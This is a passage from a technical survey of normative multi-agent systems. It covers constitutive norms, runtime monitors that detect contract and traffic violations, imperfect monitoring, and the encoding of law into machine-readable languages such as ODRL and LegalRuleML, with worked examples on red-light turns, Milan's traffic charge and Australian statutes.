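The second version is easier to maintain. If the society decides that an inherited field is property too, it adds one constitutive norm and leaves every rule about property unchanged. Boella and van der Torre compare this to programming, where an engineer can change how a data type works internally without rewriting the programs that use it. They consider the extra layer worthwhile when many regulative norms share the same conditions or the law changes often.

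The paper also corrects the 2004 version of the logic, in which everything counted as itself, so a fence would have been among the legal categories. In the corrected version, the input "fenced" yields only the output "property". This is right for a legal classification, but an archive of only the output would record the property without the fence that supports it. The record therefore needs to include the brute facts separately.

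### Situated Artificial Institutions

*Coupling the normative regulation with the constitutive state management* (de Brito, Hübner and Boissier, 2019) describes Situated Artificial Institutions, a model that tracks when statuses begin and end. In this model, a constitutive rule ⟨x, y, t, m⟩ means that x counts as y once the event t has happened and for as long as the condition m holds. Here x may be an agent who counts as the auctioneer, an event that counts as a bid, or a state of affairs, such as twenty people in a room, that counts as a quorum.

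The constitutive state is the set of all assignments in force at a given moment. If m stops holding, the assignment disappears from that state, along with any further status that depended on it.

Norms refer to this state, not to raw events. For example, the norm "Firefighters must evacuate insecure zones" contains no names, buttons or coordinates. The monitor looks up who currently counts as a firefighter, creates an obligation for each of them, and checks whether anything they do counts as an evacuation.

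In the paper's example, people manage a crisis by placing tagged objects on interactive tables. Putting a certain object at coordinates (2,2) counts as evacuating the town centre, and so does sending a particular message.

1. Bob checks in at the mayor's table, so he counts as the mayor. Tom, Jim and Ana check in at the fire brigade's table and count as firefighters. The town centre has 200 inhabitants and counts as secure, which makes its evacuation the mayor's duty.
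2. Bob puts the object at (2,2) and has fulfilled his duty.
3. The crisis enters its emergency phase. The centre, which now has 50 inhabitants, counts as insecure, so each of the three firefighters must evacuate it.
4. Tom puts down the object and Jim sends the message. Both have fulfilled their duty.
5. The emergency ends and the centre counts as secure again. Ana has done neither, so she has violated her duty.

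From the raw events alone, an outsider would see only an object on a table at (2,2). With the constitutive rules, an auditor can see why the object's position discharged Bob's duty. She can also see that the centre still had 50 people in it after Bob had "evacuated" it, which a log of fulfilled obligations alone would not show.

Ana's violation depends on how the designer modelled evacuation. The designer treated it as an event, which each firefighter has to produce separately. If it had been modelled as a state of the town centre, one firefighter's success would have fulfilled everybody's duty, as de Brito and colleagues explain with a similar case, and Ana would not have committed a violation even if she had acted the same way.

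In this model, an agent who stops counting as a firefighter loses the duties of one, and the monitor files these lapsed duties under "deactivated", together with the duties that agents fulfilled. If the norm allows a violation to be repaired, even a duty that the agent has already violated is filed there. Somebody could thus clear her record by leaving the table. De Brito and colleagues acknowledge that other designs could keep obligations in force after the agent loses the status. The record should at least include the reason each duty ended.

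### Rules that a monitor can run

A monitor has to apply all these rules while events are still coming in. Alvarez-Napagao (2015), in *Bringing social reality to Multiagent and Service architectures*, translated both constitutive and regulative norms into production rules, which are instructions of the form "when these facts are present, add or remove that one". A production system starts from the facts and applies every rule that matches them, so it can respond to each new event without being queried, whereas Prolog works backwards from a query.

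Before applying any norm, the system uses an ontology of events, a fixed vocabulary, to translate what happens outside it into brute facts or institutional events. The thesis implements this translation in the rule engine Drools and in the programming language Clojure. Its use cases include a smart pill dispenser and the video game Grand Theft Auto IV, where a norm forbids passing a red light. Such a norm is easier to test in a game, where the software already has the exact position of every car, than on a real street, where the car has to estimate these positions.

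### The red light, from the sensor upward

Two constitutive rules are enough to supply the word that the red-light derivations took for granted:

- The default: ⇒C safe
- The limit: within_limit →C ¬safe

The default has no conditions, so a turn counts as safe unless the limit, which is a strict rule, makes it unsafe.

This version of the logic cannot compare 0.80 with 1.00, so the fact "within_limit" must come from ordinary program code. Neufeld calls such code a labelling function, which takes the current state and returns the basic statements true in it. For the car that passed the rubbish bin, the result depends on the limit in that code.

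| | Limit of 1 m | Limit of 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Measured gap | 0.80 m | 0.80 m |
| Is "within_limit" a fact? | Yes | No |
| The turn counts as | Unsafe, under the strict rule | Safe, by default |
| Exception for right turns on red | Does not apply | Applies |
| Verdict | Forbidden | Permitted |

The two derivations differ only in a number in the labelling function, which is outside the norm base, so an auditor who compared the two norm bases line by line would find them identical. It would be better to treat the number as part of a constitutive norm, "a gap of less than 1 metre counts as within the limit", and to store that norm with the others.

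The default rule also changes what happens when a sensor fails. In the earlier derivation, nothing established that the turn was safe, so the car was not allowed to make it. With the default, a car that measures no gap has no "within_limit" among its facts, so the turn counts as safe and the car may go. An engineer can prevent this by replacing the default with gap_measured ⇒C safe, so that a turn counts as safe only if the car has measured the gap. If the log records only "safe", it doesn't show which of the two rules the car used.

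The word "safe" can mislead a reader. The program tests only the distance to the nearest object, whereas a person who calls a turn safe has probably also considered the speed, the rain and the child on the kerb. Jones and colleagues object to this kind of shortcut in a model of normative power, where a label such as professor(x) marks who can exercise a power but only the accompanying English text explains what exercising it means. They accept that programs have to simplify, but argue that without a fuller account for comparison, nobody can tell what the simplification left out.

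### What the record has to contain

To rebuild the verdict on the turn months later, somebody would need at least:

- the raw reading of 0.80 metres, with the time and the sensor it came from
- the constitutive rule that the program applied to it, including the limit
- the version of that rule in force at the time
- the author of that version
- the resulting institutional fact, "unsafe"

Without the raw reading, nobody can tell whether the turn would have been lawful under another limit. The version matters because companies update their software. If the car turned in March and the company lowered the limit to half a metre in May, an engineer who reruns the March data in June will get the result "permitted" and may honestly report that the car did nothing wrong.

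Rules can also change retroactively. King, Dignum and Jonker describe a monarch who enacts a law that all fences must be white, after which parliament retroactively repeals the monarch's power to enact laws. The repeal also invalidates the fence law, so an owner with a brown fence never broke it. (King and colleagues note that the European Convention on Human Rights does not allow changes that make somebody a criminal in retrospect.) A record therefore has to keep the classification that applied at the time, even if a later rule replaces it. Otherwise nobody could explain why an official fined the owner of the brown fence.

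The author's name tells a forum whom to question and helps it settle whether the rule was valid. In Jones and Sergot's terms, saving a file with a new number in it counts as changing the limit only if the person who saved it had the power to change it. A junior engineer who typed 0.5 to stop a test car from stalling may not have had that power, and the record should let the forum find out. The same question arises for the class hierarchies that policy engines use to sort files and tools, as a later section describes.

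### Where the first fact comes from

A sceptic could reply that this only moves the dispute to how the gap was measured. The record begins with a gap of 0.80 metres, but no sensor measures that gap directly. A camera produces pixels and a laser scanner produces points, which software then groups into objects to locate the edge of the bin and calculate the distance. None of the norms provides a check on any of these steps.

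The models described so far mostly assume that this problem is already solved. De Brito and colleagues state in a footnote that the elements of the environment are available "thanks to reliable interfaces", and Neufeld requires only that some labelling function exists. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti, 2018) makes the link more explicit by defining a "grounding", a set of pairs that connects the roles, actions and objects of an institution with particular agents, behaviours and things. When children play football in a meadow, for example, the grounding pairs the goalposts with two trees and the role of goalkeeper with a boy called Tom. Robots can use the same rules with a different grounding.

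An investigator could read such a list and dispute any line of it. But in the football example of Tomic and colleagues, the ball's position has values such as "front half" and "goal area", so somebody or something has decided which area the ball is in before the grounding begins.

Further constitutive norms can cover earlier steps, but eventually the program has to accept some fact without a rule. For example, a rule might count a reading as a gap only if a technician has calibrated the sensor within the past year. The dispute would then be about the calibration. If a neural network decides that a shape is a bin, there may be no written criterion, and that step is as opaque as the learned policies that choose the car's actions.

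The sceptic is right about this, but it is still an advantage to know where the dispute is. Without a trace, the pedestrian insists that the turn was dangerous, the company insists that it was permitted, and they have little to discuss. With one, they can ask separate questions:

- Was the gap really 0.80 metres? Footage from a street camera might settle this.
- Is 1 metre the right limit? This is a question for whoever chose the number, and perhaps for a regulator.
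- Should a rubbish bin matter at all? Section 21453 protects pedestrians and other vehicles, and a bin is neither. If the bin was the only thing nearby, the encoded rule may simply be stricter than the law.

The trace helps most with the limit and the bin, because both depend on written rules that anyone can examine without access to the car. It helps much less with the gap. If a faulty scanner reports 0.80 metres when the true distance is 0.40, the record will look in order, and the program will correctly derive "permitted" from it under the half-metre limit. To detect the error, an investigator needs evidence from another source, or at least the scanner's original points, which the car may have deleted after calculating the distance.

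## Monitors that detect and report violations, 2001 to 2021

The derivations for the right turn on red dealt with a single moment, but many duties last longer. A customer may have a week to pay an invoice, and nobody can tell whether she has broken the contract until the week is over. A monitor for such a duty has to record when it began, what would fulfil it and when the time ran out. Early systems for software agents mostly avoided this tracking by making forbidden actions impossible.

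### From prevention to detection

In 2001 Marc Esteva and colleagues in Barcelona published a formal model of electronic institutions, which are software environments where agents trade or negotiate under fixed rules. An institution consists of scenes, such as buyer registration or an auction, and each scene has a protocol that sets out which messages an agent in a given role may send at each point. In AMELI, the middleware for these institutions, each agent sends its messages through a program called a governor, which forwards only those that the protocol allows, so a bid made after bidding has closed does not reach the auctioneer.

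This kind of regimentation suits rules about who may say what and when. It suits obligations less well, because a governor can hold back a message but can't make a buyer pay. Roshankish and Fornara, in *A Methodology for Formalizing Different Types of Norms*, describe obligations as very difficult to regiment. Prevention also requires looking ahead. A car that is still going fast twenty metres before a red light can't stop in time, so a guard that checks only the next move would intervene too late. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues, in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead*, warn that a norm may be enforceable in theory but not in practice.

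Regimentation also assumes that somebody controls the agents or everything they act through. *Decentralized Runtime Norm Enforcement* (Testerink, 2017) gives the example of a smart road that sends speed limits and lane instructions to autonomous cars. The manufacturers probably won't share their source code with the road's operator, so the operator can't guarantee that the cars will obey, but it can still observe them and penalise violations.

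Systems that let agents break rules need a monitor to detect violations. *Monitoring norms*, a 2018 survey by Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, found that most architectures for norm-governed agents treated the monitor as an abstract component and that few included a working one. The survey lists influential systems that often lacked a working monitor, AMELI among them. It describes a few designs as pioneering, including a monitor for electronic contracts that Sanjay Modgil and colleagues published in *Artificial Intelligence and Law* in 2015.

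### A monitor for contracts

The contract monitor treats the agents as black boxes and relies entirely on outside observers, which can be banks, websites or people. The observers report whether particular statements about the world are true. The monitor compares these reports with the norms and notifies a manager, which imposes any sanctions.

In the prototype, an airport service site called Heathhedge repairs engines for a manufacturer. The monitor needs to know what type of norm it is dealing with, whom the norm binds, and three conditions. For Heathhedge's duty to repair an engine within a week, these are roughly:

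- **Activation:** Heathhedge receives a repair order.
- **Condition:** Heathhedge has reported the repair, or the seven days are not yet over.
- **Expiration:** Heathhedge has reported the repair, or the seven days are over.

The monitor turns each norm into a transition network, a diagram of states connected by arrows. The label on an arrow gives the observation that triggers the move and the observer who may report it. Every network has the same five states:

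1. **Abstract:** the norm exists, but nothing has activated it.
2. **Active:** an order has arrived.
3. **Violated:** the condition does not hold.
4. **Not violated:** the condition holds.
5. **Expired:** the norm no longer applies to this order.

When an order arrives, the monitor copies the network and moves the copy to "active". Ten orders therefore produce ten separate obligations, and Heathhedge can violate three of them and fulfil the rest.

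The prototype ran days as minutes to save time. An order arrives at 13:00, so the deadline is 13:07, and the obligation moves to "not violated" while the time is running. In one scenario, Heathhedge sends a message at 13:04 saying that it has repaired the engine, and the monitor reports that the obligation has expired after being fulfilled. In another, no message has arrived by 13:08, so the monitor reports a violation followed by expiry.

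The algorithm always checks whether an obligation has been violated before checking whether it has expired, because the same event can cause both. For example, a traffic warden who finds a car parked on a yellow line must post a penalty notice or call a tow truck before leaving. If he leaves without doing either, he violates the obligation and also causes it to expire. A monitor that checked for expiry first would move straight from "not violated" to "expired" and wrongly report that he had done his duty.

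Some obligations can switch repeatedly between "violated" and "not violated". A driver who must keep to the left violates the obligation whenever she is on the right, and its status returns to "not violated" when she moves back. When her journey ends, the obligation expires and the monitor reports its outcome based on its last state. If she spent an hour on the right and the final minute on the left, the obligation would be reported as fulfilled. The monitor notifies the manager of each violation as it happens, but an archive that kept only the final status would omit these violations.

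The monitor's explanation of a violation is the label on the arrow that led to it. In one of the contracts, for example, a buyer who has heard that the goods are in stock has seven days either to cancel the order or to accept it and have the finance department pay. Two arrows lead to "violated", one for a missing acceptance and one for a missing payment, so the label helps to show which department was at fault.

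But a label gives only the immediate cause. Suppose Heathhedge orders a bearing from a supplier that the contract forbids, after the permitted supplier has replied that it has none in stock. The monitor would report the forbidden order without mentioning the reply, even if the observer had relayed both. The designers proposed to draw on all the relayed messages in future, and to add networks for events that no norm regulates but that might help to explain a violation, such as late deliveries of parts. (Whether an empty warehouse excuses Heathhedge is a question for a forum.)

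### Agreeing in advance on what will count

The contract monitor works only if the parties first agree which observable facts count as fulfilling or violating each norm, and whom they trust to report those facts. This means adopting constitutive norms, in the sense used for the red light.

Payment shows why this is necessary. If the obligation to pay counts as fulfilled when the supplier confirms receipt, the supplier can stay silent and get an honest customer sanctioned. If it counts as fulfilled when the customer sends a message saying it has paid, the customer can send the message and keep the money. In the designers' solution, both sides agree that the obligation is fulfilled when the money is in the supplier's account, and an independent observer reports whether it is there. A written agreement of this kind also makes it harder for either side to contest a sanction.

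The prototype does not follow this advice. Heathhedge's own message that it has repaired the engine counts as the repair, so it could avoid a sanction by sending the message without repairing the engine. The designers themselves call this choice "unwise".

Prior agreement is realistic between two companies that sign a contract. But a pedestrian at a red light has never agreed with a car manufacturer that a gap of one metre counts as safe, and she has no say in whose sensors supply the evidence. A legislature or regulator would have to make these choices for her.

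### Monitors that keep the history

A transition network shows the current state of an obligation. Other monitors use the event calculus, a logic that Robert Kowalski and Marek Sergot devised in the mid-1980s. Its rules state which events start or end a fluent, a fact that can change over time. For example, an order starts the fluent "Heathhedge owes a repair" and a completed repair ends it. The monitor works out which fluents held at which times from the list of events, so an auditor can check what Heathhedge owed last Thursday as easily as what it owes today.

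Dastani and colleagues describe two such tools. The program jRec updates the fluents as each new event arrives. ComMon monitors commitments between agents, including those with real-time deadlines, and displays each commitment as a row of coloured bars next to the event history. This display is more useful than a single status for reconstructing a dispute, though it depends just as much on whether the recorded events took place.

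### One obligation from start to finish

In the T-Norm model, which Nicoletta Fornara and others introduced in 2021, the life cycle is part of the norm itself. A norm has the form ON … THEN … ELSE. When an activating event happens, the program creates a record, called a deontic relation, for one particular obligation or prohibition and calculates any deadline. If the regulated action happens in time, an obligation counts as fulfilled. If time runs out first, the ELSE part applies and the obligation counts as violated. For a prohibition, the two outcomes are reversed.

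Roshankish and Fornara illustrate this with a rule based on Milan's limited traffic zone, under which an agent who enters between 7:30 and 19:30 must pay 5 euros before midnight. Here is how two obligations might develop under their encoding on an imaginary 3 March.

| Time | Event | Carla's obligation | Bruno's obligation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | Neither car has entered the zone | Inactive | Inactive |
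| 08:12 | Carla's car enters | Active | Inactive |
| 08:40 | Bruno's car enters, with his sister at the wheel | Active | Active |
| 13:05 | Carla pays 5 euros for her entry | Fulfilled | Active |
| 21:30 | Bruno's sister pays 5 euros for the entry of his car | Fulfilled | Active |
| 24:00 | The deadline passes | Fulfilled | Violated |

Bruno is in violation even though the city received the 5 euros. The English rule puts the duty on whoever enters the zone, while the encoding puts it on the vehicle's owner, presumably because a camera can read a number plate but can't identify a driver. The encoding also accepts payment only from the owner, and a payment of 6 euros would not match either. It applies only after 07:30:00, so the owner of a car recorded at exactly that time owes nothing.

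A useful violation report for Bruno would look something like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Norm | Entry charge for the limited traffic zone, version in force on 3 March |
| Activating event | Entry of Bruno's car, 3 March, 08:40 |
| Debtor | Bruno, as owner of the car |
| Required action | Payment of 5 euros to the city, by the debtor, for this entry |
| Deadline | 3 March, 24:00 |
| Time of violation | 3 March, 24:00 |
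| Time of detection | 4 March, 00:02 |
| Evidence | Camera reading of the number plate, entry in the vehicle register, search of the payment system |
| State at the deadline | No matching payment |
| Related observations | 5 euros from Bruno's sister for the same entry at 21:30, not matched because she is not the debtor |
| Available alternatives | Bruno could have paid at any time between 08:40 and 24:00 |
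| Reason for non-payment | Unknown |

T-Norm stores the norm that generated the obligation, the activating event, the debtor, and the event that settled the matter, which here is the arrival of the deadline. These are enough to send Bruno a fine. The related observations are what he would need to contest it, because without them he appears simply not to have paid. A monitor that discards every event that fails to match a norm can't supply them afterwards. (The available alternatives are trivial here, but they matter more in the reports of learning agents, which a later section covers.)

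Some deontic relations have no debtor at first. Under another rule in the same paper, Italian libraries may not lend a DVD until two years after its release. Each release creates one prohibition for all libraries, and each library that lends the DVD too early adds a violation to the same record.

The way a norm is phrased also determines what the log contains. Suppose pupils must be back in their classrooms within five minutes of the school bell. If this is an obligation, the log has an entry for every pupil, whether on time or late. Roshankish and Fornara point out that it's more efficient to forbid pupils to remain in the courtyard after the five minutes, because the monitor then needs to record only violations. But that log doesn't distinguish a pupil who returned to class from one who left the school and went home, since neither has an entry.

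### Two runs that look the same

The log can also be empty because the monitor could not tell whether anybody broke the rule. *Norm Approximation for Imperfect Monitors* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2014) analyses this using a road with a speed limit of 60 miles per hour between positions 1 and 3. For simplicity, a car at position 2 can travel at only 60, 70 or 80. The camera there can detect only whether the car is going faster than 70.

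| | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | Car identified | Car identified |
| True speed at position 2 | 60 mph | 70 mph |
| Camera's reading at position 2 | 70 or less | 70 or less |
| Position 3 | Car identified | Car identified |
| Did the car break the limit? | No | Yes |

The monitor receives exactly the same information in both runs. The paper makes this precise by describing a monitor as a set of yes-or-no questions that it can ask about a state. Two states are indistinguishable if they give the same answers to all the questions, and two runs are indistinguishable if they are so at every step. For a given run and norm, the monitor then returns one of three verdicts:

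- **Violation**, if every run that is indistinguishable from this one violates the norm.
- **No violation**, if every such run obeys the norm.
- **Undefined**, if some of them violate it and others obey it.

Runs A and B both get the verdict "undefined", while a car at 80 gets "violation". No car that completes the stretch can get "no violation", because the camera cannot distinguish even the most careful driver from one doing 70. The camera can therefore prove that a driver broke the limit, but not that a driver kept to it.

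Many systems log only the violations they detect, so their logs don't distinguish "no violation" from "undefined". The road's operator could not use a year of empty logs to show that traffic had obeyed the limit, because the logs could also be empty if every car had driven at 70. The operator could remove the ambiguity by also logging undefined verdicts, but on this road that would add an entry for nearly every car.

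Alechina and colleagues call a monitor perfect for a norm if it never returns "undefined". They prove that a monitor is perfect whenever its questions can express the norm's activating condition, content and deadline. Whether a monitor is perfect also depends on what the agents can do. If the road were open only to lorries that can't go faster than 60, the same camera would be perfect, because Run B could not happen.

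*Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) classifies monitors by their relation to a set of norms, with ideal, correct and faulty monitors among the types. As Dastani and colleagues summarise the results, a program can check whether a monitor is sufficient for a norm, meaning that it always correctly detects a violation. A designer can run this check before deploying the monitor, and its computational complexity is no higher than that of model checking, the standard technique for verifying a software design against a formula of the same logic. An auditor who receives an empty log could reasonably ask for the result of such a check. An empty log from a monitor that passed would be good evidence of compliance, as long as the monitor's observations were true.

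Heathhedge could repair the engine and send its message at 13:04, or send the same message at 13:04 without repairing anything. The contract monitor cannot distinguish these two runs. It reports the obligation as fulfilled in both, rather than "undefined", because the parties agreed that the message counts as the repair. In the second run, the log therefore records a repair that never took place, which is more misleading than an empty entry.

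### Approximate norms, better sensors and other witnesses

If a monitor can't check a norm, the designer can replace the norm with one the monitor can check. Alechina and colleagues show how to calculate the best replacement. Anyone who violates the replacement must also have violated the original norm, so the system never punishes anyone who obeyed it. Among the norms that meet this requirement, the best is the one that misses the fewest violations.

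For an obligation, the method widens what counts as compliance to include everything the monitor cannot distinguish from it. It narrows the activating condition and the deadline to cases the monitor can identify with certainty. In the road example, "be at position 2 at 60" becomes "be at position 2 at 60 or 70", so the best limit this camera can enforce is 70. The calculation can take exponential time in the worst case, and the paper shows that the problem itself is hard, so a better algorithm would probably not help much.

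The replacement is fair to drivers, but it makes the log harder to interpret. The statutory limit is still 60 while the monitor applies a limit of 70, so an entry of "no violation" is true under the monitor's limit but may be false under the statute. The log should state which norm the monitor applied. Alechina and colleagues note that agents that plan around the rules also have reason to find out which norm is in force. An agent that only wants to avoid fines would then drive at 70.

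Better cameras would catch more speeding, but covering a whole motorway with them is usually too expensive. An operator might have to choose between a few accurate cameras, which leave most of the road unobserved, and many crude ones, which cover more of it but miss moderate speeding. Krzisch, Oren and Meneguzzi, in *Bounded-Monitor Placement in Normative Environments*, treat this as a budgeting problem in which each possible monitor has a price and can observe only part of the environment. Criado, in *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, objects that many proposals ignore the resources that monitoring requires, and describes a monitor that selects which resources to deploy. When monitoring is selective, an auditor needs to know what was left unobserved.

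*Norm Monitoring Through Observation Sharing*, by Testerink, Dastani and Meyer, describes how a network of monitors can pool observations without a central organiser. Suppose two cameras stand two miles apart and each records only number plates and times. Neither can detect speeding alone. But if a car passes the second camera 100 seconds after the first, it has averaged 72 miles per hour and must have broken a limit of 60. An average below 60 does not rule out speeding, because the driver may have done 80 and then stopped.

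Sharing takes time, so the monitors may detect a violation only after a delay. This is one reason to record the time of violation and the time of detection in separate fields of the report. Sharing also moves personal data around. Testerink notes that rules on sensitive data may forbid gathering it all in one place, which would rule out a central monitor even where one would be more accurate.

A monitor may be able to infer some events that nobody observed. If a camera inside Milan's zone registers a car that no camera at the edge recorded, the monitor can infer that the car entered, but not when, and the time of entry determines whether the owner owes 5 euros. A report should therefore mark the entry as inferred.

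Finally, other agents can act as witnesses. A neighbouring car may have measured the speed that the camera couldn't, and customers are often the first to know that a delivery is late. But Dastani and colleagues ask why an agent should help, since monitoring uses its resources and it may have strategic reasons to report inaccurately, like the supplier who keeps quiet about a payment. The designers of the contract monitor suggest placing observers under norms of their own, with sanctions for false reports. In their example, a trader on eBay has more reason to trust PayPal's reports if PayPal faces sanctions for misreporting, even though eBay then owned PayPal. Someone then has to monitor PayPal, and that monitor may also be imperfect.

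## Turning law and policy text into machine-readable rules, 2008 to 2026

The rules a monitor applies may differ from the text they were translated from. For example, the encoded charge for Milan's traffic zone applied to the vehicle's owner instead of the driver. The change would not appear in the monitor's log. Finding it requires comparing the code with the original text, which is much easier if the code includes a reference to that text and the name of the person who translated it.

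### ODRL

The Open Digital Rights Language (ODRL) began in 2001 as a way to state the terms of use for digital content. In February 2018 it became a recommendation of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. Older policy languages such as Rei had similar aims.

An ODRL policy is a group of rules, and each rule is a permission, a prohibition or a duty. According to W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2*, a rule can name the party that issues it, the party it applies to, the action, the target and any constraints. A photographer could use these fields to let a magazine print a picture until December and to forbid its use in advertising.

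In practice, a prohibition in W3C's *ODRL Information Model 2.2* is an ordinary norm that people can violate. The standard lets policy writers attach a remedy to a prohibition, and a remedy would be pointless if nobody could break the rule. However, the standard defines a prohibition as "the inability to exercise an Action over an Asset", which sounds like regimentation, where violation is impossible.

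The language has no rule type for constitutive norms, so the photographer's policy can't include a rule about what counts as advertising. The recommendation defines only two actions, and groups of users add others in separate specifications called profiles. An auditor would need the profile as well as the policy.

ODRL also handles conflicts crudely. A policy's author chooses one conflict strategy for the whole policy: permissions override prohibitions, prohibitions override permissions, or any conflict makes the policy void. For a right turn on red, the permission to make a safe turn has to override the ban on proceeding, but a "no turn on red" sign has to override that permission. No single setting achieves both. The author would have to make the absence of a sign a condition of the permission, and do the same for every later exception to it.

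ODRL's most serious gap for accountability is that it has no formal semantics, meaning no mathematical definition of when somebody has complied with a policy. Roshankish and Fornara point out that a program therefore can't check compliance automatically. They describe an extension that translates ODRL policies into InstAL, a language for institutional rules that has a formal semantics. A program can then check compliance and explain which parts of the policy led to a breach.

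### LegalRuleML

Lawyers need more information about a rule than ODRL provides, such as which legislature made it and when it was in force. *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021), from the standards organisation OASIS, defines an XML vocabulary for recording this information. XML is a common way of labelling the parts of a document so that programs can find them.

LegalRuleML has constitutive and regulative rules, strict and defeasible rules, defeaters and priorities, so it can express everything in the red-light derivations. It also links each rule to the legal text it represents, on the ground that only the text is legally binding. One provision may need several rules and one rule may draw on several provisions, so the format allows both, and a link can point to a single word of the text.

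The standard includes a worked example based on section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act, the ban on unlicensed credit business. In simplified notation, its core is:

- **ps1:** Person(x) ⇒ [FORB] EngageCreditActivity(x)
- **ps2:** HasLicence(x) ⇒ [PERM] EngageCreditActivity(x)
- **Priority:** ps2 > ps1

The first rule forbids everyone to engage in credit activities. The second permits licence holders to do so and overrides the first. An auditor could trace the first rule back to the law through the following fields. The source and priority entries come from the standard's example, and the others illustrate how an encoder could complete the record.

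| Auditor's question | Field in LegalRuleML | Entry for rule ps1 |
|---|---|---|
| Which text does the rule represent? | Legal source, linked by an association | The official online copy of section 29 |
| Who made the law? | Authority | The Parliament of Australia |
| Where does it apply? | Jurisdiction | Australia |
| When did it apply? | Temporal characteristic | Dates of entry into force and of any repeal |
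| Who encoded it? | Role, filled by an agent | The coder's name |
| Does anyone read it differently? | Alternatives | Any rival encoding of section 29 |
| Which rule overrides it? | Override | ps2 |

Penalties can be dated as well as rules. In one of the standard's illustrations, statutory damages are 500 dollars in 2000, 750 in 2006 and 1,000 in 2010, and the program selects the amount in force at the time of the offence. This solves part of the problem in the red-light case, where an engineer got the wrong verdict by rerunning March's data under May's rules.

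Section 29 also shows the value of keeping penalties separate from rules. Governatori and colleagues had encoded it as a chain in which a lender who paid the penalty had complied to a lower degree. The LegalRuleML version puts the civil penalty in its own statement and links it to a violation of ps1 in another, so an unlicensed lender who pays 2,000 penalty units has still broken the rule.

### Checking the example against the statute

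The link to the source is useful only if somebody follows it. A reader who compares the example with section 29 will find several differences.

The Act requires a licence "authorising the person to engage in the credit activity", but the encoded rule, ps2, requires only a licence. Taken literally, ps2 would let a company licensed for one kind of credit activity engage in any other.

The penalties raise a similar question. The Act provides for 200 criminal penalty units, two years in prison, or both. The example lists them in sequence, and LegalRuleML normally represents a penalty as a list in which each item takes effect only after a violation of the items before it. On that reading, prison becomes possible only if the offender fails to pay, a condition the Act does not contain.

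The code is correct, but the standard's commentary reverses the priority, giving the general prohibition precedence over the permission. A lawyer who read only the commentary would conclude that the encoding bans licensed lenders from lending.

Bartolini, Lenzini and Santos, who worked on a formal model of the European Union's data protection regulation, point out that legal experts have to validate its formulas but are unlikely to know the notation. LegalRuleML has a field for a paraphrase in ordinary language, but the paraphrase has no effect on what the program does, so a lawyer may approve a paraphrase that misdescribes the coded rule.

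The format has other limits:

- It records when a norm is valid but does not model times within the conduct that the norm regulates, such as when a taxpayer must file a return. A monitor for deadlines needs something like the T-Norm model as well.
- It leaves the definitions of legal concepts to outside vocabularies.
- It is not tied to any particular logic, so an auditor also needs to know which reasoning program ran the rules.
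- The fields for source, author, authority and date are all optional. A file can conform to the standard and still be impossible to trace.

Early use of the standard seems to have been mostly academic. OASIS announced in 2021 that it had received four statements of use, three of them from organisations where the standard's chairs or editors worked.

### How three lawyers encoded the same Act

Governments have also pursued encoded law, under the name "Rules as Code". New Zealand, France and the Australian state of New South Wales were among the first to try it. Some projects encode existing legislation, while others draft the legal text and the code together. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) reports that people long treated encoding as literal translation, but that recent research questions this assumption.

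*Encoding legislation* (Witt, Huggins and colleagues, 2023) reports a late 2020 test of whether competent people produce roughly the same code from the same legal text, as they should if encoding were literal translation. Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together on an encoding project, encoded sections of Australia's Copyright Act in Turnip, a programming language based on defeasible deontic logic. In Turnip, a coder first defines "atoms", mostly statements that can be true or false, such as "the work is a computer program", and then combines them into rules.

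In the first week, each participant had up to 7.5 hours to encode four exceptions to copyright infringement (research or study, criticism or review, parody or satire, and news reporting) and could not talk to the others. At the start of the second week, they met for two hours and agreed on the key atoms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright is, which works it covers and what infringes it.

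A program measured agreement by dividing the number of atoms or rules that two coders shared by the average number they had written. The researchers then standardised capital letters and tenses in the files, removed words like "the", repaired rules that would not run, and measured agreement again.

| Average agreement between pairs of coders | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms, as submitted | 4.27% | 57.64% |
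| Atoms, after cleaning | 39.62% | 84.86% |
| Rules, as submitted | 0% | 1.01% |
| Rules, after cleaning | 16.85% | 38.72% |

The paper's introduction presents the rise from 4.27 to 57.64 per cent as an increase in the similarity of the rules, but those figures are for atoms. The meeting gave the coders a shared vocabulary, but they still combined its terms in different ways. Even after cleaning, they shared fewer than two-fifths of their rules.

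Witt and colleagues acknowledge that three people are too few to generalise from. The sections also differed between the weeks, so the second set may have been easier to encode in the same way. The participants were colleagues who shared conventions for naming and formatting, so strangers would probably have agreed less.

### Differences that matter and differences that don't

The measure compares the wording of the code, so it counts some harmless differences as disagreement. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C" as a single rule and another as two equivalent rules.

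Other, less obvious differences can change the result when a fact is missing. Section 31(1)(c) gives the copyright owner an exclusive right over certain commercial rentals, except where the work is a computer program. One participant wrote a single rule with the condition "not a computer program". Another wrote a general rule and a stronger exception for computer programs. Witt and colleagues consider both technically sound, but in defeasible deontic logic a negative condition normally has to be proved. If nobody has entered whether the work is a computer program, the first version yields no exclusive right, while the second yields one by default. The default rule for "safe" at the red light also reached its conclusion by default when a sensor failed.

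The participants also disagreed about how finely to divide the text. One treated "research or study" as a single atom, while another wrote eight, with separate ones for research and for study. An Australian court had considered the two words separately in a 1990 case, so the finer version was closer to the law. Witt and colleagues reconciled the versions with a constitutive rule under which any of the eight atoms counts as "research or study". They recommend starting with fine distinctions, because a coder can combine them later.

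The clearest legal differences concern section 40(2), which lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" in deciding whether a use is fair. Two participants encoded these as obligations, but the third encoded them as plain statements, so ignoring them would break no rule in that version. Only one of the three encodings printed in the paper mentions how much of the work was copied. A program using either of the others could correctly derive that a decision-maker had considered every matter on its list, even if they had ignored the amount copied.

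### Testing verdicts instead of wording

A better test would run each encoding on the same cases and compare the results with the judgement of experts or courts. Witt and colleagues call this acceptance testing and make it the last step of their method, but they did only a preliminary version with selected case law.

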